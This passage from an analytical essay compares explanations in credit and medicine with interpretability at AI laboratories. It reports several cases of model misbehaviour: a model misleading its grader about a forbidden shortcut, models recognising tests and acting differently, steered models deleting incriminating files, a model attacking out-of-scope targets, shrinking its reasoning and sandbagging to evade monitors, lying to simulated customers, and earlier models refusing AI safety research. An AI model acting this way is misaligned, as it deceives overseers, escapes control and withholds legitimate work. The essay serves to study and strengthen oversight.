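*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from other clinical studies that nearly all kinds of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but do not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. The effect also depends on the reader. In one set of experiments on skin disease, explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes.

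In medicine, therefore, some explanations change many decisions, despite the familiar claim that they change few. But the trials seldom show doctors using an explanation to work out that the model is wrong. Frontier interpretability has a similar aim, since researchers read a model's activations largely to find faults. However, researchers can take days to check a suspected fault and can run experiments on the model, whereas a clinician has to decide about the patient.

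### Engineers who use explanations to fix models

The people who can investigate a fault in this way are usually engineers. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Most of the explanations went to engineers who were debugging a model or checking it before launch, and few reached the people the model made decisions about. Engineers were the readers in five of the eight uses the paper details, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators were the readers in the other three.

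One company in the study supplied explanations to lenders. It generated Shapley values only after a lender's loan officers had looked at the model's output and decided whether to override it, so the explanations could not have changed their decisions. Before launch, however, the lender's risk analysts reviewed Shapley values to see whether the model relied on the factors a person would use, and at that stage an explanation could still stop the model from launching.

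Another company built models to recognise drivers' facial expressions. Heat maps showed that its cheek-raise detector relied on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. The company reduced such problems by training separate models for signs such as yawns and closed eyes, and feeding their results into a final model simple enough to make clear which signs mattered. But its engineers could interpret heat maps only one video at a time. They had about 100 million frames, and averaging the maps across them produced nothing useful.

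Other methods failed even with expert readers. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was slow and often picked out the same few unusual drivers for everybody. One research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, but that it sometimes became a formality.

These engineers are the older record's closest counterpart to a laboratory's interpretability team. They can change the model, and they can check an explanation before acting on it. A misleading heat map may waste an engineer's afternoon, but it can lead a clinician to the wrong diagnosis. The 2026 practitioner survey, which included many people who debug models, is consistent with this comparison.

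The comparison is limited because none of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed a method for explaining a whole model, whereas frontier researchers look for mechanisms that affect many outputs. Bhatt and colleagues also did not count how many faults engineers found, how many they repaired, or how many they would have found anyway. This part of the record is the most relevant to AI laboratories, but researchers have measured it least. It gives some reason to expect useful repairs but little idea of how often they will occur.

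### The validator's power to say no

A bank's validators have less control over a model than its engineers do, but more independence. Data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that financial organisations must put every model through an internal audit by risk and legal teams. The auditors check whether the design makes sense, compare the model with alternatives and test its predictions against past outcomes. They also check whether small changes to the inputs cause large jumps in the output, which can mean that the model is unstable.

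Explanations mainly help people check a model's design, by showing when it relies on implausible inputs. But a model that relies on the expected inputs can still combine them badly, and an unfamiliar input may be a real predictor nobody had noticed. Checking a model against human expectations is better at catching obvious mistakes than at discovering anything new.

Validators matter to the comparison with AI laboratories because a validator's decision about a model resembles a laboratory's decision about whether to release one. Under the supervisors' guidance, a validator should have the independence and standing to challenge the developers. No study cited here counts how many models validators rejected because of an explanation, and the results for clinicians are not evidence about validators.

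### One company in every role

In medicine, a clue about a faulty model may have to pass through several organisations. A clinician notices something odd, the software company holds the model and its training data, and a hospital manager decides whether to keep the product. At a frontier laboratory, the same company holds the weights, studies the activations, repairs the model and decides whether to release it, so an interpretability researcher who suspects a problem with the training data can ask a colleague to search it.

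The route from explanation to decision can be short, as Claude's replies in Russian show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes how an early version of the model answered in Russian when a distressed user, drinking vodka late at night, wrote to it in English. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder and with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words.

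The user begins by writing that their mother is asleep in the next room. At the word "next", before any mention of vodka, the oracle gave the description "the text opens with Russian", and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active. A few words later, at "sitting", the oracle described the message as broken English that was probably translated from Russian. This description was a far more specific clue than the Russian reply itself, and it suggested that the model had learned to treat certain English prompts as translations and answer them in the original language.

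This clue led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and later find, training data in which only the prompts had been translated. The internal reading appears to have had a modest effect, changing where the researchers looked. It may have saved them time, but they might have found the same data without it, because the fault was visible in the model's replies and a simple search could list every English prompt with a foreign-language answer.

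What happened next is less clear. The February 2026 system card describes the problem as one in earlier versions of the model and gives no cause or remedy. The May 2026 case study gives the probable cause but does not report that Anthropic corrected or removed the data. Anthropic may well have taken this obvious step, but the language switching could also have faded for other reasons. Anthropic reports that another early fault, in which the model recalled instructions from a fictional company, became much rarer in the final version without any targeted fix.

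The case is therefore incomplete by the test for a changed decision, since it doesn't establish that anyone repaired the model because of the internal reading. It does show that a laboratory can trace a strange reply to the training examples that likely caused it, which clinicians using a commercial X-ray program could hardly do.

The same system card gives a fuller account of a repair that began with an outside complaint about model behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told Anthropic that two earlier Claude models refused some requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reproduced the refusals and set out to reduce them in Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's test, the refusal rate fell from around 60 percent to 14 percent. The system card does not attribute any of the improvement to interpretability.

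### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

A laboratory can act as quickly on a finding that bears on a model's release as on one that bears on its training. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The reason it gives in the model's system card is a "large increase in capabilities," not an interpretability finding. Anthropic says it is using the model in a defensive cybersecurity program with a limited set of partners.

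The program, Project Glasswing, lets organisations use the model to look for weaknesses in important software. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 additional organisations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the decision to the damage attackers could do with the model, which could find previously unknown flaws in nearly all major software. This danger comes from what the model can do, and researchers can measure it by giving the model software to attack.

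Anthropic did have evidence from inside the model. In one training exercise, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the text from their natural language autoencoder described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, but the autoencoder's text added evidence about its purpose.

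That finding bears on whether people can trust the model, but Anthropic did not give it as a reason for withholding the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require the decision either, according to a system card passage quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think*. Internal evidence may have come up in private discussions, but on the public evidence the model's cyber abilities were enough to explain the decision, so it does not count as a release decision changed by interpretability.

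The earlier release of Opus 4.6 is similar. Anthropic used several interpretability methods in its assessment and found increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including a greater ability to hide sabotage. None of this was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment. To judge whether the model could automate a junior researcher's work, the company relied mainly on qualitative judgements and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. The rules for choosing safeguards were mostly about what the model could do. Interpretability is more useful for finding out why a model does something, so it had little chance to affect the outcome.

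### What the company loses by checking itself

When one company fills every role, problems are easier to fix but its decisions are harder to challenge. Anthropic's internal review partly resembles a bank's model validation. Specialist teams test a new model for dangerous capabilities and write a report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team critiques. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decide which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic calls the team's review independent but describes its role as giving feedback, whereas a bank's validator can delay a model.

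The people who make the final decision also have to think about the company's income and its competitors. This commercial pressure can affect how long people keep investigating an ambiguous result, even at a company like Anthropic, which has published a good deal of unflattering evidence about its own models. A bank is under similar pressure to launch a profitable credit model, which is a large part of why it separates its validators from its developers.

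Internal findings often leave room for judgement. In the case of the rigged calculator, Anthropic first found active features related to deception, and only closer study pointed to a more innocent cause, which was that Claude had worked out an answer beforehand. But features for deception also became active just after Claude answered, and the researchers concluded that it then recognised its report as misleading. They published both parts of the evidence, and their interpretation is reasonable, but an outsider would need access to the model to test a less innocent one.

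The outside evaluations described in the same card show little sign of such access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found no egregious misbehaviour in Opus 4.6 but noticed that the model often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. It gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one. Andon Labs had the model run a simulated vending-machine business, and based its report of price fixing and lies to customers on the model's actions and written reasoning.

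Both evaluators reported on text and behaviour, as did the investigators of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Important outside assessments have therefore gone ahead on that evidence alone. Some outside evaluator may still have studied a frontier model's activations, since a company could grant access under a confidentiality agreement.

Access to internals might have been especially useful to Apollo. Anthropic's researchers can suppress a model's internal recognition of a test and see whether its behaviour changes, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who can only send messages to the model cannot run an equivalent experiment.

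Outsiders can study the methods more easily than the findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and natural language autoencoders for several open-weight models. Other researchers can use these to check how often the method invents details or misses a planted fault, but not to check what Anthropic found in Claude. A claim about a particular model release therefore still depends heavily on the company's account of it.

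### What this means for the three kinds of decision

For decisions about single cases, the difference in readers gives little reason to expect more from frontier interpretability than from explainable AI in credit and medicine. A reviewer who sees a flagged conversation and an explanation of the flag is in much the same position as a clinician with an AI diagnosis. A persuasive explanation could lead the reviewer to accept the flag whether or not it is correct. A monitor that blocks an answer automatically avoids this problem because nobody uses an explanation to decide.

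The difference matters most for development decisions. The disappointing trials studied people who could not change the model, while researchers at a laboratory can follow a clue into the training data and try a repair. The engineers in the older record are a better guide to this work, and they had more encouraging results. The prediction for development decisions should therefore be clearly higher than the clinical trials alone would suggest, but not too much higher, because the case of the Russian replies is still unresolved.

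The advantages and disadvantages roughly cancel out for release decisions. The people in charge can hear about an internal finding directly and act on it at once. But they have a commercial interest in the answer, and the reviewers who might object do not make the final decision. Neither the release of Opus 4.6 nor the withholding of Mythos Preview is a public example of an internal finding changing the outcome.

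Laboratories could settle much of this by publishing a record of their audits. For each important internal finding, they would record the date, what staff had planned to do beforehand, what they did afterwards and whether ordinary testing had already found the same fault. In the Russian case, Anthropic would need to disclose whether and when it changed the data, and whether the language switching then stopped. For releases, laboratories would include the reviewers' objections and any delay or restriction that followed from an internal finding. An outside evaluator with access to the weights could then repeat a sample of the readings, including some that the company had decided not to act on. Banks could complete the comparison by reporting how many models their validators sent back because of an explanation.

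## Whether anyone is trying to defeat the explanation

A lender that refuses a loan also decides how to explain the refusal. The applicant may want to challenge the decision, while the lender would like it to stand, so the lender has reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this an adversarial context because the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. They count debugging as a cooperative context, since everyone involved wants to find the fault. They mostly count medical diagnosis as cooperative too, because a company that makes skin cancer software wants to help the doctors who use it. They argue that methods for explaining single decisions have many uses in cooperative contexts but are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial ones.

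### How a lender can choose its reasons

The argument doesn't require lenders to lie. According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so every explanation method has to make assumptions. LIME describes how the model behaves on cases similar to the applicant's, and SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. All three methods are reasonable, and they often give different answers. The lender chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference group.

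The choice is especially wide for counterfactual explanations. German Credit, a widely used test dataset, records 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant when they used a common type of opaque model. A lender that would rather not discuss one of the 20 facts could pick a true explanation that leaves it out.

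A lender can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed for a case on which they agreed. A lender could therefore choose between two similar models partly by how well their explanations would stand up to a complaint.

An outside examiner would have trouble objecting to a lender's explanation. Bordt and colleagues say the examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more would, they say, learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that anyone unwilling to give lenders this much discretion should require glass-box models instead of opaque ones.

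The lending experiments by Blattner and Spiess suggest that the lender's discretion has limits. An examiner could repeat their checks and reject any method if changing the inputs it picks reverses no more refusals than changing random inputs. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods but deny that any test can show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. The lending checks are a fair test for an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision. They are less useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination, because several sets of inputs could pass and the lender could still report the one that looks most innocent.

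### How often explanations disagree

Explanation methods often disagree in everyday work. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy as contributing to the refusal and another counted it as favouring approval.

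The interviews led to several measures of agreement. The simplest compares the *k* most important inputs according to each method:

feature agreement = (number of inputs on both lists) ÷ *k*

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts an input only if it has the same position on both lists. Suppose one method lists late payments, debt and income, and another lists debt, late payments and the age of the credit file. Feature agreement is two thirds, but rank agreement is zero.

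Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to German Credit and to COMPAS, a dataset with seven facts about each criminal defendant, which they used to predict a risk score for reoffending. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, probably because it has more inputs. Two lists of five inputs must share at least three if there are only seven to choose from, but may share none if there are 20. A lender's model with hundreds of inputs leaves even more room for disagreement. Some pairs agreed closely, including LIME and a version of SHAP on images that the researchers had divided into large regions.

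Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations, each pair for the same COMPAS prediction. In 86 percent of responses, participants settled disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. The participants had nothing to gain from either explanation, but a lender that did could choose just as arbitrarily and accurately describe this as common practice.

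*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers adjust how much explanation methods disagree about a model when they train it. This could spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. In a dispute, agreement that a lender had trained into its model would deserve little weight.

Bordt and colleagues used legal and philosophical argument and simulations, and Krishna and colleagues used experiments, interviews and a survey. Their results show that a lender has both a motive and an opportunity to exploit this freedom, but not how often lenders or makers of medical software actually do. A count of proven cases would probably be too low, because a lender can pick a convenient explanation without leaving a trace.

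Applicants also have a motive, since a reason for refusal suggests how to win approval. They could use it to improve their finances or only to look better on paper. Gaming a complex model is probably difficult, though that is poor evidence about how many people try. In the lending experiments, even the companies with specialised tools usually failed to find changes that would get an application past the large neural network, and an applicant has only a few phrases on a notice.

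### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

A credit model gives the same score for the same inputs whether a loan officer or an auditor runs it. A frontier model, however, can detect signs of a test in the text of its instructions and surroundings, and behave differently as a result.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internal activity before release. During training, statements that it was being tested became more frequent in Sonnet 4.5's output. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were among those whose activity grew most.

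The main experiment used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior from a model. In one, the model works for a company and has been passing the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to uncover this, but the model can delete the files without leaving a record during a maintenance period. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, compared with about 11 percent for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But in more than 80 percent of them, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test.

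To estimate what the model would do if it didn't recognize the test, the researchers suppressed 14 directions in its activations that they suspected helped it recognize tests. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the model's activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from its activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario", then suppressed the resulting direction at every token.

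| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, normal model | Misbehaviour, most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of AI research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing most of the directions either left misbehaviour on the honeypots at zero or raised it to between 1 and 5 percent. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the model normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. Suppressing one direction led it to delete them, so unstated recognition that it was being tested may have contributed to the refusal.

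Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might damage its judgement. To test this, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved. This makes general damage a less likely explanation, but the chosen directions could carry information about ethics as well as about tests. When steered in those directions, the model also deleted the files without its usual discussion of whether it should, so its reasoning may have suffered too.

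Anthropic concluded that test recognition explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. How much it explained depends on the test. On the honeypots, the most effective steering raised misbehaviour from 0 to almost 9 percent, close to Sonnet 4's 11 percent, and with only 100 prompts the remaining gap could easily be chance. If that steering removed test recognition and did nothing else, recognition accounted for most of the improvement on the honeypots. It accounted for very little on the sabotage test, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40 percent of the time.

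Outside observers also attributed part of the improvement to the model recognizing that it was being tested. Apollo Research could not rule out that this explained some of the model's low deception rates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thought it was not the main cause, because the model had also improved in situations that looked just like ordinary use. But he thought it still affected many results, including some for which Anthropic had not raised the issue.

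### What the audit changed

The audit changed how much Anthropic trusted its own tests. The company wrote that the model's ability to recognise tests left some doubt about several results. It called for more realistic scenarios and recommended that audits of model internals become standard before release. After early signs of the problem, it had already used another model to reject unrealistic messages during automated tests. This reduced test recognition by about 25 percent and increased misbehaviour by about 5 percent.

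Anthropic later followed the same reasoning when it chose not to report Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often said that it was being tested, and the company expected that it had also recognised tests without saying so. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind named the audit first among the case studies that had shaped his view of how to do interpretability.

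Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, the set of safeguards it uses for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic says it chose that level because of the model's performance on capability tests. The audit could still have reassured the company, but that would have changed the decision only if Anthropic would otherwise have delayed or restricted the model. Based on the published reasons, the audit changed the assessment but not the release.

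### Recognising a test without mentioning it

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured more systematically how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and used a natural language autoencoder to turn the activation at each one into text. A separate model judged whether any of the 50 texts showed awareness of a test. Two researchers checked 186 of the texts by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 percent.

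By this measure, Opus 4.6 recognised a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, the measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It also flagged ordinary user traffic at a low rate.

These percentages depend heavily on the decision to flag a transcript if any one of its 50 texts suggests a test. If the method wrongly flags a share *q* of texts, and its errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is:

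1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

An error rate of one in 1,000 texts would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts, and one in 100 would flag about 39 percent. Such errors are a real concern because the autoencoder tends to produce false details. The measure can also miss cases. In the blackmail scenario, it found less test recognition than the model openly expressed, because 50 random tokens from a long response often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions.

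The researchers had no correct answer to check the measure against, so they made changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Besides comparing tests with real use, they steered the model towards or away from recognising tests on six evaluations. The measure rose and fell as expected on all six, including some on which the model never mentioned a test. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

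The rewriting test is more convincing than the steering test because it alters only the prompt. Steering alters the activations that the autoencoder takes as input, so the text might change even if nothing like a suspicion had changed.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reached a similar conclusion by editing reasoning models' written reasoning, without looking at activations. When the researchers removed statements about being tested, covert misbehaviour became more common, and when they added such statements, it became less common.

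The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The UK AI Security Institute had some success making its tests realistic. When it ran real deployment tasks through its testing software, models could not reliably tell them from the original data, but its safety scenarios remained "somewhat recognisable".

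A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse as a result. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope and often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. UK AISI could not tell how far this suspicion affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that nothing is real, the exercises overstate the danger. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permissions. An internal sign of test recognition can therefore mean that a test result is too favourable or too harsh, and researchers have to intervene to find out which.

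### Less to read in the model's own words

A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what influenced it, which gives developers more reason to worry about unspoken recognition. Anthropic's interpretability team had this concern about Claude Mythos 5.2, which can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides detailed measurements.

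OpenAI had one model perform a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first had done. OpenAI gave the monitor the first model's written reasoning, its actions or both. The monitor's score combines the share of bad behaviour it catches with the share of good behaviour it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80 percent of bad behaviour and clears 90 percent of good behaviour scores 0.72.

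Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap was because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, except in two sets of tests. In those tests, the researchers' changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

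Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. This is limited reassurance, because in one test Astra leaked the same confidential figures as Sol but hid them less well. Monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's do in public use, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

OpenAI also found that telling Astra a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less of it. When instructed to do badly on purpose, Astra could do so without alerting the monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks it can complete without writing much.

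OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its alignment tests showed the model respecting security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. But Anthropic's doubts about Sonnet 4.5 also apply to those tests. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo said this was partly why low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

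### More valuable and less trustworthy

These results give optimists about frontier interpretability their best reason to set aside the record from credit and medicine. When a frontier model recognises a test and doesn't mention it, its internal activity may be the only direct evidence that it did. The Sonnet 4.5 audit showed that a perfect score on 100 honeypots was partly a response to being tested, which no one could have learned from the score alone. OpenAI is now looking into monitoring activations, and says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

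Pessimists can reply that internal evidence is reliable only while nothing pushes the model to defeat it. A model's internal activity can change so that a monitor reading it misses what matters, especially if developers train the model against that monitor. Written reasoning provides a warning, because Astra became better able to control its reasoning during training even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on that reasoning by grading it. Leaving a monitor out of training may therefore be necessary but not enough to keep it reliable.

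Bordt and colleagues' argument about lenders also applies to laboratories. Inside a laboratory the context is mostly cooperative, because researchers and developers both want to find faults. It becomes more adversarial when the company presents its findings to regulators or the public. Steering along the 14 directions in the Sonnet 4.5 audit produced misbehaviour rates from zero to almost 9 percent. Anthropic chose the steering strength by trial and error, to get the largest effects it could without making the model incoherent. A company looking for reassurance could have reported only a direction that produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic published the worst result, which makes its finding more credible than a reassuring one would have been.

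Adversarial pressure is a reason to expect frontier interpretability to change more than explanations have in credit and medicine, at least in decisions about how to test and train models. This pressure already affects which test results Anthropic is willing to rely on. It should make only a small difference to release decisions, since Sonnet 4.5 and Astra were both released despite known doubts about their tests. Interpretability's whole advantage could disappear if internal monitors lose their reliability, as written reasoning has begun to.

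A laboratory could look for such a decline by keeping one internal monitor out of all training decisions. It would plant the same fault in successive models and compare this monitor with the ones developers use every day. If the everyday monitors began to miss faults that the reserved one caught, training would be the likely cause. The laboratory could also compare a model's behaviour after release with its behaviour in tests run with and without steering, to learn which tests predicted it better. In lending, a regulator could sample real refusals, recompute the reasons with several methods and see whether lenders tend to choose the reasons that are hardest to contest.

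## What the law compels

Most laws about explanation govern what a company must tell people, not what it decides. A regulator that catches a lender giving convenient reasons for refusing a loan can make it give more accurate ones, but the applicant may still not get the loan. Any comparison between lenders, who must explain refusals, and AI laboratories, which look inside their models largely by choice, has to account for this limit.

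### Refusal notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that puts it into practice, generally give a lender 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low. An applicant who gets no notice, or a misleading one, can sue for any loss and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. But if the lender sends an accurate notice, the notice rules do not require it to reconsider the application or review the model.

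A notice can still lead to a different outcome if the lender used a faulty record. When a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The applicant can then get the report, dispute a mistake and apply again. To do this, the applicant needs to know which record to check, but hardly needs to know how the model weighed it.

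The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was once stricter about complex models. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on a sample form when the real reason was different. The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

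The Act and Regulation B still apply after the withdrawal, so a lender with an unexplainable model has the same duty as before, though it probably has less reason to fear that the bureau will enforce that duty strictly. NCLC, a US consumer law organisation, notes that the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice, mainly because it no longer wanted to issue guidance. The bureau did not dispute their content in the notice, and it may reinstate some of them.

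Under the 2022 circular, a lender that could not explain a model would have had to stop using it, so the duty to explain came close to being a duty to act. This fits Blattner and Spiess's report that many lenders held back from machine learning, an effect that would not show up in a count of reversed credit refusals.

### Bank supervision after SR 11-7

Inside banks, the main framework for model risk used to be SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. It advised banks to give their risk-control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that banks had relied heavily on the older framework.

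The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the principle that a model's reviewers need enough standing to get the model changed. But it contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Interpretability measures are optional, so a bank can follow the guidance without producing Shapley values.

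The guidance is more specific about how a bank should respond to problems with a model's results than to problems with its explanations. If predictions keep missing actual outcomes by more than the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. There is no similar threshold for an explanation that looks wrong, so a validator who finds that a model relies on an implausible variable has to persuade people without a numerical limit to point to.

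The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a planned request for information on banks' use of these systems. It also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Federal Reserve and the OCC now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, though mainly to gather facts and without requiring particular practices. State regulators have gone further. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) describes how they examine AI, including the generative systems that the federal guidance omits.

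In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. An adverse action notice would be a poor way to catch this, because "length of employment" could be the true reason for every refusal on which it appears. Finding the pattern would require comparing many applicants from different groups, which is a validator's or an examiner's job.

### The European right to an explanation

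In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing too low. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by failing to give meaningful information about the logic it used. The customer had to go back to court to enforce that ruling, and the second court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to supply.

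According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court answered on February 27, 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could follow it. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. If the company considers the information a trade secret, it must submit it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

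The ruling requires much more than a US notice, which need not say how a factor counted against the applicant. Its emphasis on how different data would have changed the result also helps a customer who wants a different outcome. But a company can often choose among many true counterfactuals, as Bordt and colleagues found with the German Credit dataset, and the ruling as summarised does not specify which one to report. In a trade-secrets dispute, at least, someone with no stake in the refusal sees the full information.

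The ruling connects the explanation to a right to challenge the decision. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, links it to the provision of EU data protection law that lets people give their point of view, contest an automated decision and have a human intervene. The right to human intervention is stronger than anything in Regulation B because someone must at least look at the case again, though that person may still refuse the contract.

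The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under the current text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but only where the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and only so far as other EU law does not already provide it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that credit assessment is on the list.

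It is unclear whether a refused borrower can use this right today. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The postponement covers the chapter that classifies and regulates high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Act's general starting date is still August 2, 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

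On one reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2026. On another, the right does not yet cover any credit model, because none legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules start in December 2027. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a borrower has a firmer claim under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

Article 86 does little for patients because it applies to systems listed in Annex III, and most diagnostic software falls under the AI Act through product safety law instead. The Act's requirements for systems covered that way start only in August 2028.

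### Colorado and the Food and Drug Administration

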